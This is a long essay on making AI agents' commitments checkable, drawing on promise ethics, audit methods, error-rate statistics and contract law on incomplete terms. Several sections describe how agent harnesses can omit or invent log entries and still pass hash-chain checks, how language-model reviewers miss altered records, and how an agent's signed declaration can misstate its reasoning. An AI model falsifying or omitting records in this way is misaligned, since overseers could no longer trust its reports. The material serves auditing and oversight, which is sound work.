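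Ross was arguing against W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a utilitarian who explained the duty to keep promises by the harm that breaking them does. The promisee loses the benefit and is disappointed, the promisor's reputation suffers, and people trust promises less. The last two harms occur only if somebody finds out. If the duty depended on them, it would be weaker when a breach would leave less evidence, so a person who could hide a breach would have less of a duty to keep the promise.

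The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists deathbed promises as a problem for theories that base the duty on the promisee's expectations, since a dead man has none. Someone who holds such a theory might reject Ross's verdict because the promisee is dead, but not because there is no record of the promise. If a woman promises her neighbour, with nobody else around, that she will water his plants, and he relies on her, these theories also imply that she must water them.

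Courts and protocols require evidence because they settle disputes over dealings they did not observe. A court that enforced promises on one side's word would sometimes enforce promises that nobody had made. England's Statute of Frauds (1677) therefore required a signed document for certain contracts, such as sales of land. Without one, the parties could still have a contract, but they could not sue on it.

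Some institutions go further and require a record for an act to be proper. Brandes (2026) notes in *Record Sufficiency* that the EU's Court of Justice treats a missing statement of reasons as a defect even if the decision was lawful in substance. Strict requirements are even more important in protocols, because a program that releases a payment cannot weigh testimony. Under PACT, a contract is therefore invalid unless it specifies a method of verification.

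### A claim that an outsider can check

Because a promise is about the future, an auditor checks the later claim that the debtor did what it promised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable if four elements are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. The table applies these elements to the record-cleaning job.

| Element | For the record-cleaning job |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The agreed wording, and the edition of the postal service's list that defines an address error |
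| Actions and period | Delivery of the corrected file before 17:00 UTC on Friday 11 December 2026 |
| Obtainable records and their writers | The original file (the retailer), the corrected file (the firm), the arrival time (the retailer's server) and the error count (a checking service that both sides chose) |
| Decision rule | Kept if the file arrived on time, contains all 40,000 records and has at most 199 with errors. Broken if any of these is false |

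Whether the commitment was kept can depend on which edition of the postal list is used. If the postal service renames some streets on Thursday, addresses that were correct on Wednesday become errors. If the retailer chose the edition after seeing the file, it could pick one that made the firm fail, and the firm could likewise pick one that made it pass. The records also have to be obtainable, because a log that the firm may refuse to hand over is no use to the retailer.

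The method comes from professional assurance, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against set criteria. Before accepting a job, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails at this stage.

A claim that every action followed a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is **contradicted** if the records show that at least one relevant action broke the policy. It is **supported** if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

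It is much easier to show that a debtor broke a promise not to do something than to show that the debtor kept it. Suppose a firm promised never to share a retailer's customer records. The retailer could add an invented customer, with a new email address, only to the firm's copy. An advertisement from a stranger at that address would be strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence that the firm had kept its promise.

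### The external-email case

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical case. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". This statement names no policy, period or records, so the paper replaces it with a narrower claim about March 2026. Under that claim, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

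An auditor can check the claim against the log the agent writes itself, the authorisation server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of every external delivery. The table shows what the auditor could conclude from different pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable | Settings do not show what the agent sent |
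| For one email, all three records agree, and a person approved the grant before the agent sent it | This email met the policy | The other emails still need checking |
| A user confirmed an email to a press address in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted | The policy requires a grant, not just a confirmation |
| For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost an hour of its log | This email is undecidable | The lost hour may have contained the grant |
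| The agent's signed log shows three emails, but the gateway shows four | The fourth email is undecidable | The email account is shared, so the agent may not have sent it |

The email to the press address alone settles the March claim. That finding depends on the server's log being complete for the whole time someone could have approved a grant. If the lost hour had come before this email, the auditor could not have ruled out a grant, and the email would have been undecidable too.

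The confirmation in the chat window suggests that a person wanted to send the email, but the agent's own interface recorded it, so an auditor who doubts the agent has to doubt the confirmation too. This is why the paper requires evidence that ties the authorisation to the action's arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. If a manager at the data firm clicks "OK" under "Send file?", the click doesn't show which file she approved or where it was to go. Even a grant that records every detail doesn't show that she understood what she approved. One grant can cover a batch, so nobody has to click 40,000 times.

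### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

The fourth email in the table shows a limit of signed logs. The firm signed the agent's log, which is hash-chained: each entry includes a hash of the one before it. The signature and the chain are both valid, which shows that the entries are intact (**integrity**) but not that every email has an entry (**completeness**).

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a better signature could not close this gap. In one version of March, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs them. In another, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". Having an outsider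 keep a copy of each log entry does not help, because the third email has no entry.

The auditor therefore needs an independent record, which someone outside the audited party's control writes and which would reveal a missing action. The mail gateway can provide one if every external email has to pass through it. (If staff can also send files from their phones, it can't.)

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents them. This assumption suits promises not to do something, because a dishonest debtor wants to hide what it did. A dishonest debtor that promised to do something is instead tempted to log work that never happened, so an auditor of the record-cleaning job should also look for invented entries.

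*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of falsehood on coding agents. An agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record of the run. The researchers audited 16 harness frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half and adding an invented sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed inspection every time.

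Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The unmodified release lost tool calls in this way, or for one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

### A second writer instead of a better reader

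The retailer could have a capable language model check the firm's log for anything suspicious. Dai and colleagues tested this approach on 115 records, each in an original version and a version with one careful alteration. They also kept a ledger outside the harness that logged all messages to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions or changes, which appeared only in the record.

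| Who or what checked | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, for which the researchers fixed every rule before any records existed, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain. Stronger models existed by late 2026 and might spot more alterations, but no reader can find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

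The ledger also has to cover more than the model's messages. In one test, the harness changed a failed result to a pass before the model saw it, so the message log contained the same false result as the record. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to alter, because it had stored the test program's exit code. Similarly, if the data firm's address-checking program crashes and the harness reports success, the agent might write "Done" in good faith.

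The ledger helps the retailer less than these results suggest, because the data firm would probably run it. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, but a dishonest one could rewrite both accounts. They partly solve this by comparing the ledger with copies that one model provider had kept, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. The retailer would need the firm's permission to see such copies, so it should get that permission before the work starts.

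### What the record has to contain

An independent record is of little use if it omits the details that matter. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five things that an auditor needs to establish.

| Dimension | What the auditor asks | What would answer it for the record-cleaning job |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Each address before and after the change |
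| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every detail that the agreed rule mentions |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Whether the agent, an employee or a subcontractor made the change |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | A signature that exposes later edits |

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on some detail and no relevant entry includes it, the rule is undecidable, however long the log is. Suppose the firm also promised to process the records only on servers in the EU. If its log never gives a server's location, a million entries will not settle whether it complied. (A missing detail in the log is different from a missing element in the commitment, which may still bind.)

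Their highest grade of integrity is a signed log, but the signed log in the email case was missing an email. Integrity is therefore best understood as protecting what the other dimensions provide, since it cannot make up for an action that nobody recorded.

Keeping good records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report on a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. If the agent makes one call for each of the 40,000 records, the gate adds about five and a half minutes to a 25-hour job. However, the group reporting this result also built the gate, and has not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a single system. The framework also covers only rules that a program can check. A person must still judge whether the agent disclosed anything that could identify a customer.

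### Declaring an action before taking it

The time at which someone writes a record also affects what it can prove. An explanation written after a failure may be an excuse. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, another Internet-Draft, would have agents declare each action in advance. It works in four steps:

1. The agent requests an action and submits a declaration with it, giving the action's name, its goal, the reasoning behind it and the agent's confidence from 0 to 1.
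2. A controlling component checks the declaration, signs it and adds it to a log that the agent cannot write to directly. It rejects any request that lacks a declaration.
3. The component checks whether policy allows the action and, if so, carries it out.
4. The component compares the declared action with the one carried out, and logs a match, a partial match or a mismatch.

This prevents an agent from inventing its reasons afterwards. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies. As Brandes explains, the courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later.

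A signed declaration proves what the agent declared and when, but the agent could have declared something false. Sato therefore claims too much in writing, "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." The draft's security section acknowledges this limit under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof" and warns that a compromised agent may misrepresent its reasoning.

The comparison in the last step is also limited because it checks only whether the two action names match exactly and ignores the stated goal and reasoning. If the firm's agent declares "send file" and then sends the retailer's records to a competitor, the names still match. The agent also names the action in the same message that requests it, so a match mostly shows that the component did what the agent asked. Comparing the recipient and the file's hash as well would be far more informative.

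A perfect match between what the agent declared and what it did would not show that the firm had kept its promise, because the agent could make 40,000 corrections exactly as declared and still get 300 of them wrong.

Software also cannot establish that a record is true by checking its form. Brandes took three invented records of decisions and made 164 variants, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope fields were empty. Brandes added three stricter checks, but a well-formed false record passes those too. Showing that such a record is false requires evidence from outside it, such as the corrected file itself.

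### Counting the errors

The server shows that the file arrived at 16:40, and a count confirms that it contains all 40,000 records. Only the agent's figure of 150 errors remains to be checked, and the retailer can do that from the file without reading any of the firm's logs.

Checking every address at one cent each would cost €400, a third of the price of the job, so the retailer starts by checking 1,000 randomly chosen records for €10. It finds 2 errors, a rate of 0.2%, which is well below the promised limit of 0.5%. But a sample this small can understate the error rate by chance. If the file had exactly 200 errors, which would break the promise, about 12% of such samples would still contain 2 errors or fewer.

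A 95% confidence interval shows how much the sample leaves open. Its upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample of 1,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 2 errors or fewer:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 p (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500 p² (1 − p)⁹⁹⁸ = 0.025

Solving for p gives an upper limit of about 0.72%, or about 288 errors in the whole file. The lower limit, calculated similarly, is 0.02%, or about 10 errors. The promised limit is between the two, so we can't tell at this level of confidence whether the claim is true. The table shows the verdict for each possible result.

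| Errors in a sample of 1,000 | 95% interval for the error rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upper limit 0.37% | Kept |
| 1 to 10 | Includes 0.5% | Undecidable |
| 11 or more | Lower limit at least 0.55% | Broken |

The parties have to choose the statistical rule before they see the sample. With 1 error, the upper limit of this interval is 0.56%, so the matter stays open. Some statisticians would instead use a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of error in one direction only. That limit is 0.47%, so the firm would pass. With 2 errors, the one-sided limit is 0.63%, and the claim can't be decided under either rule.

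Evidence that is "undecidable" here can still favor one side. A civil court usually asks only which account is more likely, and 2 errors in 1,000 suggest that the firm kept its promise. But a program that applied the 95% rule would not release the payment on this evidence. The two sides should therefore agree on whether the firm must show success or the retailer must show failure.

A larger sample might not help much. If the agent's figure is right, the true rate is 0.375%, so close to the limit that the retailer would probably have to check about a quarter of the file to be confident. It may as well check everything. Suppose it does, and the checking service finds 150 records with errors:

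150 / 40,000 = 0.375%

There is no sampling uncertainty left, and 150 is below 200, so the firm has kept its promise.

This assumes that the checking service finds every error. If it misses a quarter of them, the file has 200 errors and the firm has broken its promise. The risk is greater if the firm used the same service to correct the addresses, because the service would overlook the same mistakes twice. The retailer can test the service by putting 100 known errors into a copy of the file. If the service finds 95 of them, the original file probably has about 158 errors, and the firm has still kept its promise.

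## What an incomplete declaration is worth

The retailer could determine whether 150 errors counted as success because the two sides had agreed on a file, an error limit, a deadline and an edition of the postal list. Agents' declarations seldom contain that much. A declaration is incomplete if it leaves out an element that somebody needs to identify the obligation, perform it or judge whether it was met. An incomplete declaration may still be very useful to the retailer, depending on what is missing and whose rules apply.

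### Five possible statuses

Suppose the data firm's agent writes, "We'll clean your 40,000 customer records by Friday, at a price to be agreed," and the retailer's agent accepts. On Wednesday the firm takes a better-paid job and drops this one.

Samuel Williston, who led the drafting of the first Restatement of Contracts (1932), would have concluded that the firm owed nothing. Speidel (1982) explains in *Restatement Second* that Williston thought the law could not attach an obligation to such a promise, because either side could refuse any price the other proposed. This could be harsh on a supplier who had already started work. She had no contract claim, even if she could prove the going rate, and could recover the value of her work only if it had benefited the customer or was separable from the rest. Strict protocols produce the same result, because a program that finds no price has no substitute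 to use.

A milder view is that the commitment exists in outline but is not yet in force. The clearest formal version is Fornara and Colombetti's precommitment, which binds nobody until the hearer accepts it.

Arthur Corbin, a major critic of Williston, thought courts should complete a bargain the parties meant to conclude, because filling the gap with reasonable market terms is usually fairer to both than refusing to enforce it. A court that followed Corbin would set the price at €1,200, based on the usual three cents a record, and hold the firm to the job.

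A commitment can also be binding even if nobody can judge whether the debtor kept it. FPF treats commitments with no provision for checking this way, and most moralists would too, as Ross's example of the deathbed promise showed. This status fits a declaration that lacks evidence better than one that lacks a price.

Finally, even if the firm doesn't owe the retailer clean records, it might owe a warning. T. M. Scanlon defended a separate principle for people who lead others, even carelessly, to expect something of them. If they have good reason to believe that the others will suffer a significant loss by relying on that expectation, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A warning is often enough. On this view, the firm could drop the job, but it should have told the retailer on Wednesday, while there was still time to hire someone else.

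### How certain a contract has to be

Corbin's view largely prevailed in American law. Section 33 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which course notes from NYU Law reproduce, requires the terms of a contract to be "reasonably certain". They are certain enough if they give a court a basis for deciding whether a breach occurred and choosing a remedy. The record-cleaning deal could pass this test without a price. If no file arrives by Friday, the breach is obvious. If the retailer then pays another firm €1,700 to rush work that would reasonably have cost €1,200, its loss is €500.

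The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted with variations, applies the same idea to sales of goods. Under section 2-204(3), which appears in the New York State Senate's *Formation in General*, a contract with open terms does not fail for indefiniteness if the parties intended to make a contract and there is a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. Under section 2-305, if the parties meant to conclude a sale but did not agree on a price, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time for delivery. If they meant to be bound only once they agreed on a price, and never did, there is no contract.

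Record cleaning is a service, so the Code does not govern it directly. But section 204 of the Restatement has a similar rule that covers every kind of bargain and lets a court supply a reasonable term where the parties have omitted an essential one.

The outcome then depends on whether the parties meant to conclude a bargain. Under the Restatement, a court asks whether the retailer in fact understood the firm to be committing itself, and whether the firm knew this or had reason to know it. A substantial chance of being understood that way can be enough. The words "to be agreed" count against a bargain, but later conduct can outweigh them. If the retailer has sent its file and the firm has cleaned 10,000 records, the firm can hardly claim that they were still negotiating.

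Speidel thought this test a real improvement but complained that the Restatement gave courts no method for choosing the missing term once they had decided to supply it. The older rule survives in Am Jur 2d's *Contracts § 180*, part of an American legal encyclopedia, which states that failure to agree on even one essential term leaves nothing to enforce, then adds that the parties need not specify every term precisely. These two statements are compatible only if few terms count as essential.

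The United Nations convention on international sales, known as the CISG, looks stricter. Under article 14, reprinted in CISG-online's *Art. 14 CISG*, a proposal is sufficiently definite if it indicates the goods and fixes the quantity and price, or provides a way to determine them. It can do this implicitly, as when a customer orders from a supplier with a published price list. Yet article 55 supplies the usual market price for contracts that were validly concluded without one. Mistelis (2005), in *Article 55 CISG*, calls the relation between the two articles the main controversy about article 55, since it is hard to see how a contract could be valid without a price if a valid offer needs one. This problem does not arise under UNIDROIT's model rules because an offer need not determine the price, according to UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*.

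Other critics think article 14 requires too little. Mondaq reports the objection that goods, quantity and price are not enough for an offer when the time or place of delivery, or even the packaging, matters to the deal. Delivery time might matter, for example, to a retailer whose mailing goes out on Friday evening.

### A van on credit and 100,000 standards of timber

Two English cases show why courts fill some gaps and not others. In *Scammell & Nephew Ltd v Ouston* (1940), the Oustons ordered a new van, offering their old vehicle in part exchange. Their order stated that they could pay the balance "on hire purchase terms over a period of two years". Scammell backed out, and the Oustons sued. Four lower-court judges found a contract, but the House of Lords, then the highest British court, found none.

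Viscount Maugham listed what the phrase left open. Either Scammell or a finance company might have provided the credit. Scammell might have received £168 in instalments or as a lump sum. Nobody had settled the interest, or what would happen if the Oustons stopped paying. The Lord Chancellor had at first wanted to save the deal by treating it as a sale that would lapse if the Oustons could not get finance. He gave up that approach because the phrase was too vague to have a definite meaning without further agreement between the parties.

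The agreement in *Hillas v Arcos* (1932) left far more open. Hillas, a timber merchant, agreed to buy 22,000 standards (a measure of volume) of Russian softwood "of fair specification" in 1930. According to Lloyd's Law Reports, the agreement also gave Hillas an option to buy 100,000 standards in 1931, at 5% below the official price list. The option did not specify the kinds, sizes or qualities of wood, or the ports. Arcos, the seller, sold its whole 1931 output to another buyer, and Hillas sued.

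Arcos's only defence at trial was that the parties had cancelled the agreement. As the House of Lords' judgment in *Hillas & Company Ltd v Arcos Ltd* records, a jury rejected this, and at the later hearing to assess damages Arcos argued for the first time that there had never been a contract. The Court of Appeal unanimously accepted the new argument, but the House of Lords reversed its decision and restored the award of £30,000.

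The results differed because of the evidence available to fill the gap, not the size of the gap. The timber deal was enormous and vague, while the Oustons and Scammell had settled nearly everything about one van. But Hillas and Arcos traded in a market with known grades and an official price list, and had carried out the 1930 purchase without serious trouble. A court could use this to work out what a fair selection of timber would be. Hire-purchase agreements took many forms, and nothing in the dealings between the Oustons and Scammell pointed to one of them. Viscount Maugham himself noted in *Scammell* that courts readily supply terms for parties who know their trade well.

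The same distinction applies to an agent's messages. "We'll clean your records on the same terms as in October" is like the timber option if there was an October job. "We'll clean them on our partner terms" is like the van if the firm has six sets of partner terms and has never dealt with this retailer.

### Silence and agreements to agree

Leaving a term out is usually less risky than reserving it for later agreement. In *Wells v Devani* (UK Supreme Court, 2019), the estate agent Devani told Wells by telephone that his commission was 2% plus tax, but they never discussed what would trigger payment. Devani found a housing trust that bought Wells's seven unsold flats for £2.1 million, and Wells refused to pay him.

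The Court of Appeal sided with Wells. Lord Justice Lewison reasoned that a court may imply terms into a contract only once a contract exists. Estate agents' commissions can fall due on several events, so a deal that named none was incomplete, and the court could not imply a term to complete it. The Supreme Court did not need an implied term because it interpreted the conversation itself. It held that when a seller agrees to pay commission for finding a buyer, the only sensible meaning is that he will pay when the sale completes, out of the proceeds. Devani's commission came to £42,000 before tax, less a third because he had not given Wells the written information that a statute required.

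Lewison's point is logically sound, but it matters less than it seems to, because people in very few conversations mean only what they literally say. Similarly, "We'll clean your customer records by Friday" leaves out its antecedent, but nobody could have understood it as a promise to do the work even if the retailer didn't hand over its file.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Morris v Swanton Care*. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* explains that the seller of a company could earn extra payments for his consultancy services for four years and for "such further period as shall reasonably be agreed". The court held that the provision for a further period was an agreement to agree and unenforceable. No market or custom fixes how long two parties should extend a consultancy.

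Even an express agreement to agree can be enforceable if there is a standard for settling what was left open. In 2018 KSY Juice Blends agreed to supply Citrosuco with 1,200 tonnes a year of an orange-juice by-product for three years. The contract fixed a price for the first 400 tonnes each year and left the other 800 "at open price to be fixed". The High Court held that part unenforceable, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in 2025 and implied a reasonable or market price, according to Gowling WLG's *Agreement with open price clause upheld by Court of Appeal*. Writing "price to be agreed" is therefore a poor way for an agent to avoid commitment. A firm that wants to remain free should have its agent write that nothing binds either side until both have confirmed a price.

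### Vague promises and who settles their meaning

A promise can contain every element and still be vague. Suppose the data firm promises to "clean" the records but names no error limit. The firm clearly breaks its promise if it returns the file untouched, and clearly keeps its promise if 10 errors remain. Only the cases in between, such as 250 errors, are doubtful, so vagueness alone is no reason to think there was no promise. The remaining question is who decides the doubtful cases.

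A promisor should not be free to choose whatever meaning suits him. William Paley, an English moral philosopher, illustrated this in 1785 with the story of the conqueror Timur, who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered. The garrison surrendered, and he buried the soldiers alive. Paley held that a promisor must keep a promise in the sense in which he believed the promisee understood it. This rule also protects the promisor, because a promisee cannot enlarge the promise by secretly hoping for more.

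Paley's rule depends on what the promisor believed, which makes it hard to apply when a language model chose the words. The Restatement's "reason to know" test works better here. A firm that advertises "clean records" to shops that mail catalogues has reason to know that the shops will expect correct addresses as well as no duplicates.

Theories that emphasise the promisee's authority don't necessarily let her decide what an incomplete promise covers. H. L. A. Hart, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, limited this authority to "some specific matter", and the promise has to determine what that matter is. A woman whose friend has promised her a lift home may insist on the lift or let him off, but she may not decide that "home" means her parents' house in Scotland. Likewise, the retailer can waive the Friday deadline, but it can't declare afterwards that "clean" meant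 no errors at all.

The parties can also let one side fill in details later. *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that under the Uniform Commercial Code, that side must do so in good faith and within commercially reasonable limits. If the contract lets the retailer set the error limit later, 0.5% might be reasonable, but a limit of zero chosen to avoid paying would not be. If neither side has this job, UNIDROIT's model rules favor interpreting an unclear term against the party that supplied it. That seems right for agents too, because the firm whose agent wrote "clean" could most easily have made it write something clearer.

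### Waiting for acceptance or rejecting the record

Software has to do something with an incomplete message as soon as it arrives. In Fornara and Colombetti's language, the retailer's request can stand as a precommitment until the firm answers. According to the summary of the model in Agent Communications Vault's *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication*, the firm can also do the work without replying, which moves the precommitment straight to "fulfilled".

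This handles a missing acceptance but not a missing term, because a precommitment must already include its time interval. If the retailer's agent leaves out the deadline, the firm's acceptance will not supply one.

Strict validation treats every gap in a declaration the same way. Before the agents in *GenCoord* act on a proposed commitment, a program checks that the required fields are present and have the right types, and rejects proposals with duplicate fields or stray text at the end. This is sensible when an agent is about to move building materials, because a wrong quantity is much easier to correct before the materials move.

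Strictness can also waste good work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build working AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built an agent to check cases against a policy. The agent returned the policy it had applied, the violations it had found and a summary, but omitted the required yes-or-no field for whether the case complied. All 50 samples failed in each of three trials. A person could probably have inferred many of the answers from the lists of violations.

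A complete form does not guarantee a complete declaration either. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they had restricted content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule the platform cited. (A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades.) A firm's agent that must fill in an "error limit" field may likewise write "industry standard". Even meaningful entries may leave the legal effect open, so two firms with identical records can disagree about what they owe. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) point out in *From Conversations to Commitments* that a data format can fix the fields of an acceptance, while the application decides whether that acceptance creates a commercial commitment.

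Some designs allow outcomes other than acceptance and rejection. Wang and colleagues let each required check on an agent's action come out as pass, fail or unknown, and never treat unknown as a pass. A failure blocks the action. An unknown either goes to someone with authority to resolve it or puts the action on hold, with a condition for resuming and an expiry time. A system that treated declarations this way could hold the retailer's order until Wednesday at noon and let it lapse if the price was still missing.

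The simplest remedy for an incomplete declaration is to ask for what is missing. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) sketches a record for an agent that rebooks business trips. Under this record, if the time of the traveller's meeting is missing, the agent must ask for it instead of guessing. The example is an untested illustration, but asking suits conversations between agents well because a question and answer may take only a few seconds.

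### Who gains from a gap

Strict rules reward people who keep their terms vague. The trial judge in *Wells v Devani* found that Wells and his business partner had tried to use the lack of a written agreement to deprive two estate agencies of their commissions. Arcos argued that its contract was too vague only after its first defence had failed. An operator selling goods could exploit a strict protocol by having its agent sound definite in conversation but leave one required field blank. The operator could then perform if prices fell and withdraw if they rose.

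Filling gaps can also hurt the party that made the promise. Suppose the data firm was so busy that it would not have taken the job for less than €2,000. If a court sets the price at €1,200, the firm must work for €800 less than its minimum. The firm took that risk by promising before it had a price, but it never considered the term that now binds it. The danger grows when software supplies the defaults, since a marketplace could set them to favour whichever side pays its fees.

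The better rule depends on whether anybody has relied on the declaration. Before work starts, rejecting an incomplete message does almost no harm, because the two agents can complete it and try again. After the retailer has sent its file and turned down another supplier, rejection leaves it with a loss that the firm helped to cause. Protocols should therefore reject incomplete declarations when a deal begins, but courts should be lenient about missing details once the parties have acted on the deal. A firm that let its customer rely on an incomplete record should not be able to use the protocol's strictness as a defence.

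### Lesser duties

When a deal fails for uncertainty, the disappointed party may still recover something. Lord Wright suggested in *Hillas* that the parties could at least have a binding contract to negotiate. English courts rejected the idea, and in 1974 Lord Diplock called it an attractive theory but bad law. In *Walford v Miles*, the sellers of a business had promised to stop negotiating with other buyers and then sold to one of them. Estates Gazette reports that most of the Court of Appeal thought the parties had made only an unenforceable agreement to negotiate. The trial judge had nevertheless awarded the would-be buyers £700 for costs caused by the sellers' misrepresentations.

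UNIDROIT's model rules go further and make a party that negotiates in bad faith liable for the losses it causes. Under both approaches, this compensation normally covers wasted costs, not the profit from the deal. If the retailer spent €150 preparing its file because the firm falsely assured it that no other customer was competing for the slot, it might recover the €150, but it would not get clean records.

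American law offers a remedy between these duties and a full contract. Under section 34 of the Restatement, reliance on an agreement can justify a contractual remedy even if some uncertainty remains. If the firm had already handled 10,000 records when its agreement with the retailer failed for lack of a price, a court could still make the retailer pay a reasonable amount for that work.

### The six elements, one at a time

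The table shows what usually follows when one element is missing. Price is not among the six because many promises have none.

| Missing element | In morality | In contract law | In a strict protocol | How to cure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Context may show who promised; otherwise nobody did | Context may identify the party; otherwise there is no contract | Rejected | Ask for the debtor's legal name |
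| Domain of effect | No change | The court's own rules select a legal system | No change, since the protocol supplies its own rules | Name the law or the platform's terms |
| Scope and targets | Binds in the clear cases | Trade and past dealings may fill the gap; otherwise there is no contract | Rejected if blank, often accepted if vague | List the records and the result |
| Time bounds | Due within a sensible time | Due within a reasonable time, unless the parties reserved the date for later agreement | Rejected | Set a date and time |
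| Required capabilities | Binds unless both sides can see that the act is impossible | Usually binds, and the debtor pays for failure | Usually accepted, because few formats ask | Run a trial, or add a condition |
| Evidence and audit | Binds | Binds, but the creditor may be unable to prove a breach | Rejected if the format requires a method of verification | Choose the records, the checker and the decision rule |

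The original sentence lacks a domain, capabilities and evidence. None of these gaps would normally stop it from binding the data firm morally or in contract law, although a protocol like PACT would reject it. The effect of each element is easiest to see by completing the sentence first, with the firm's registered name in place of "the data firm":

> Under Dutch law, the data firm will correct the retailer's file of 40,000 customer records before 17:00 UTC on Friday 11 December 2026, leaving fewer than 200 with address errors. It has the tools, access and budget to do this. A checking service that both sides chose will count the errors.

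If the declaration leaves out who will do the work, the promise becomes "Your customer records will be cleaned by Friday." The retailer can still tell who is speaking if this appears on the firm's own website, but on a marketplace with a dozen sellers, it may have only a forecast rather than a commitment from a particular seller.

If the domain is missing, the firm still owes the work, but perhaps under an unexpected law. Suppose the retailer is in Dublin and the firm is in California. Under EU rules, an Irish court would normally apply the law of the place where the service provider is based, so Californian law would determine how certain the contract's terms must be.

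"We'll clean your records" is harder to enforce if the retailer has one database for its shops and another for its website. Earlier messages may show which one both sides meant. If each side reasonably meant a different database, there may be no contract. An English court reached that result in 1864, when a buyer and a seller of cotton had different ships in mind, both called *Peerless*.

A missing deadline does less damage. The cleaning takes 25 hours, so a court might treat several days as a reasonable time, or less if the firm knew that the retailer's mailing was due on Friday. But a reasonable time could run into the following week, so the retailer cannot safely plan a mailing around it.

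Leaving capabilities out of the declaration does not change what the firm owes, and ordinary contracts seldom mention the supplier's tools. The retailer does lose an early warning, but it can replace that with a trial run on 100 records.

If a declaration does not say what evidence would show it was kept, the parties can often agree on it after delivery. The corrected file still exists, so they can choose someone to count its errors the following week. They could not do the same for a promise to keep the records confidential, because nobody can go back and log who opened the file on Wednesday.

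## Writing the commitment in machine-readable form

Agents can avoid many of these gaps by exchanging a structured record instead of a sentence. Most current proposals use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, such as `"deadline": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"`.

A format for commitments has to name the parties and fix the content so that neither side can alter it later. It should let a program reject a faulty record before anyone relies on it and, once the deal is made, compute whether the commitment is still conditional, due, kept or broken.

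### Computing the state from recorded events

Chopra and Singh designed their language, Cupid, largely for this last purpose. They separate a commitment's schema, which is a template, from its instances, the particular commitments that arise when events fit the template. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, a template for cleaning jobs could be:

```
commitment CleanRecords firm to retailer
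create Acceptance
detach FileArrival [ , Acceptance + 2 days]
discharge Delivery [ , FileArrival + 3 days]
  where errors < 200
```

The firm's acceptance creates the commitment. If the file arrives within two days, the firm owes the work unconditionally. The firm then discharges the commitment by delivering a file with fewer than 200 errors within three days of receiving the original. Suppose the firm has accepted four jobs and a program checks them at noon on Friday 11 December.

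| Job | Accepted | File arrived | Delivered | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday 10:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 16:00, 150 errors | Discharged |
| B | Monday 10:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | No | Violated |
| C | Monday 11:00 | No | No | Expired |
| D | Wednesday 15:00 | Thursday 10:00 | No | Detached, due by Sunday 10:00 |

The firm's database stores only the events, and Cupid defines each state in the last column as a query over them. The query for violated commitments, for example, selects every job with an acceptance and a timely file but no adequate delivery before the deadline. An agent therefore cannot mark a job "discharged" by editing a status field, although it could still record a delivery that never happened.

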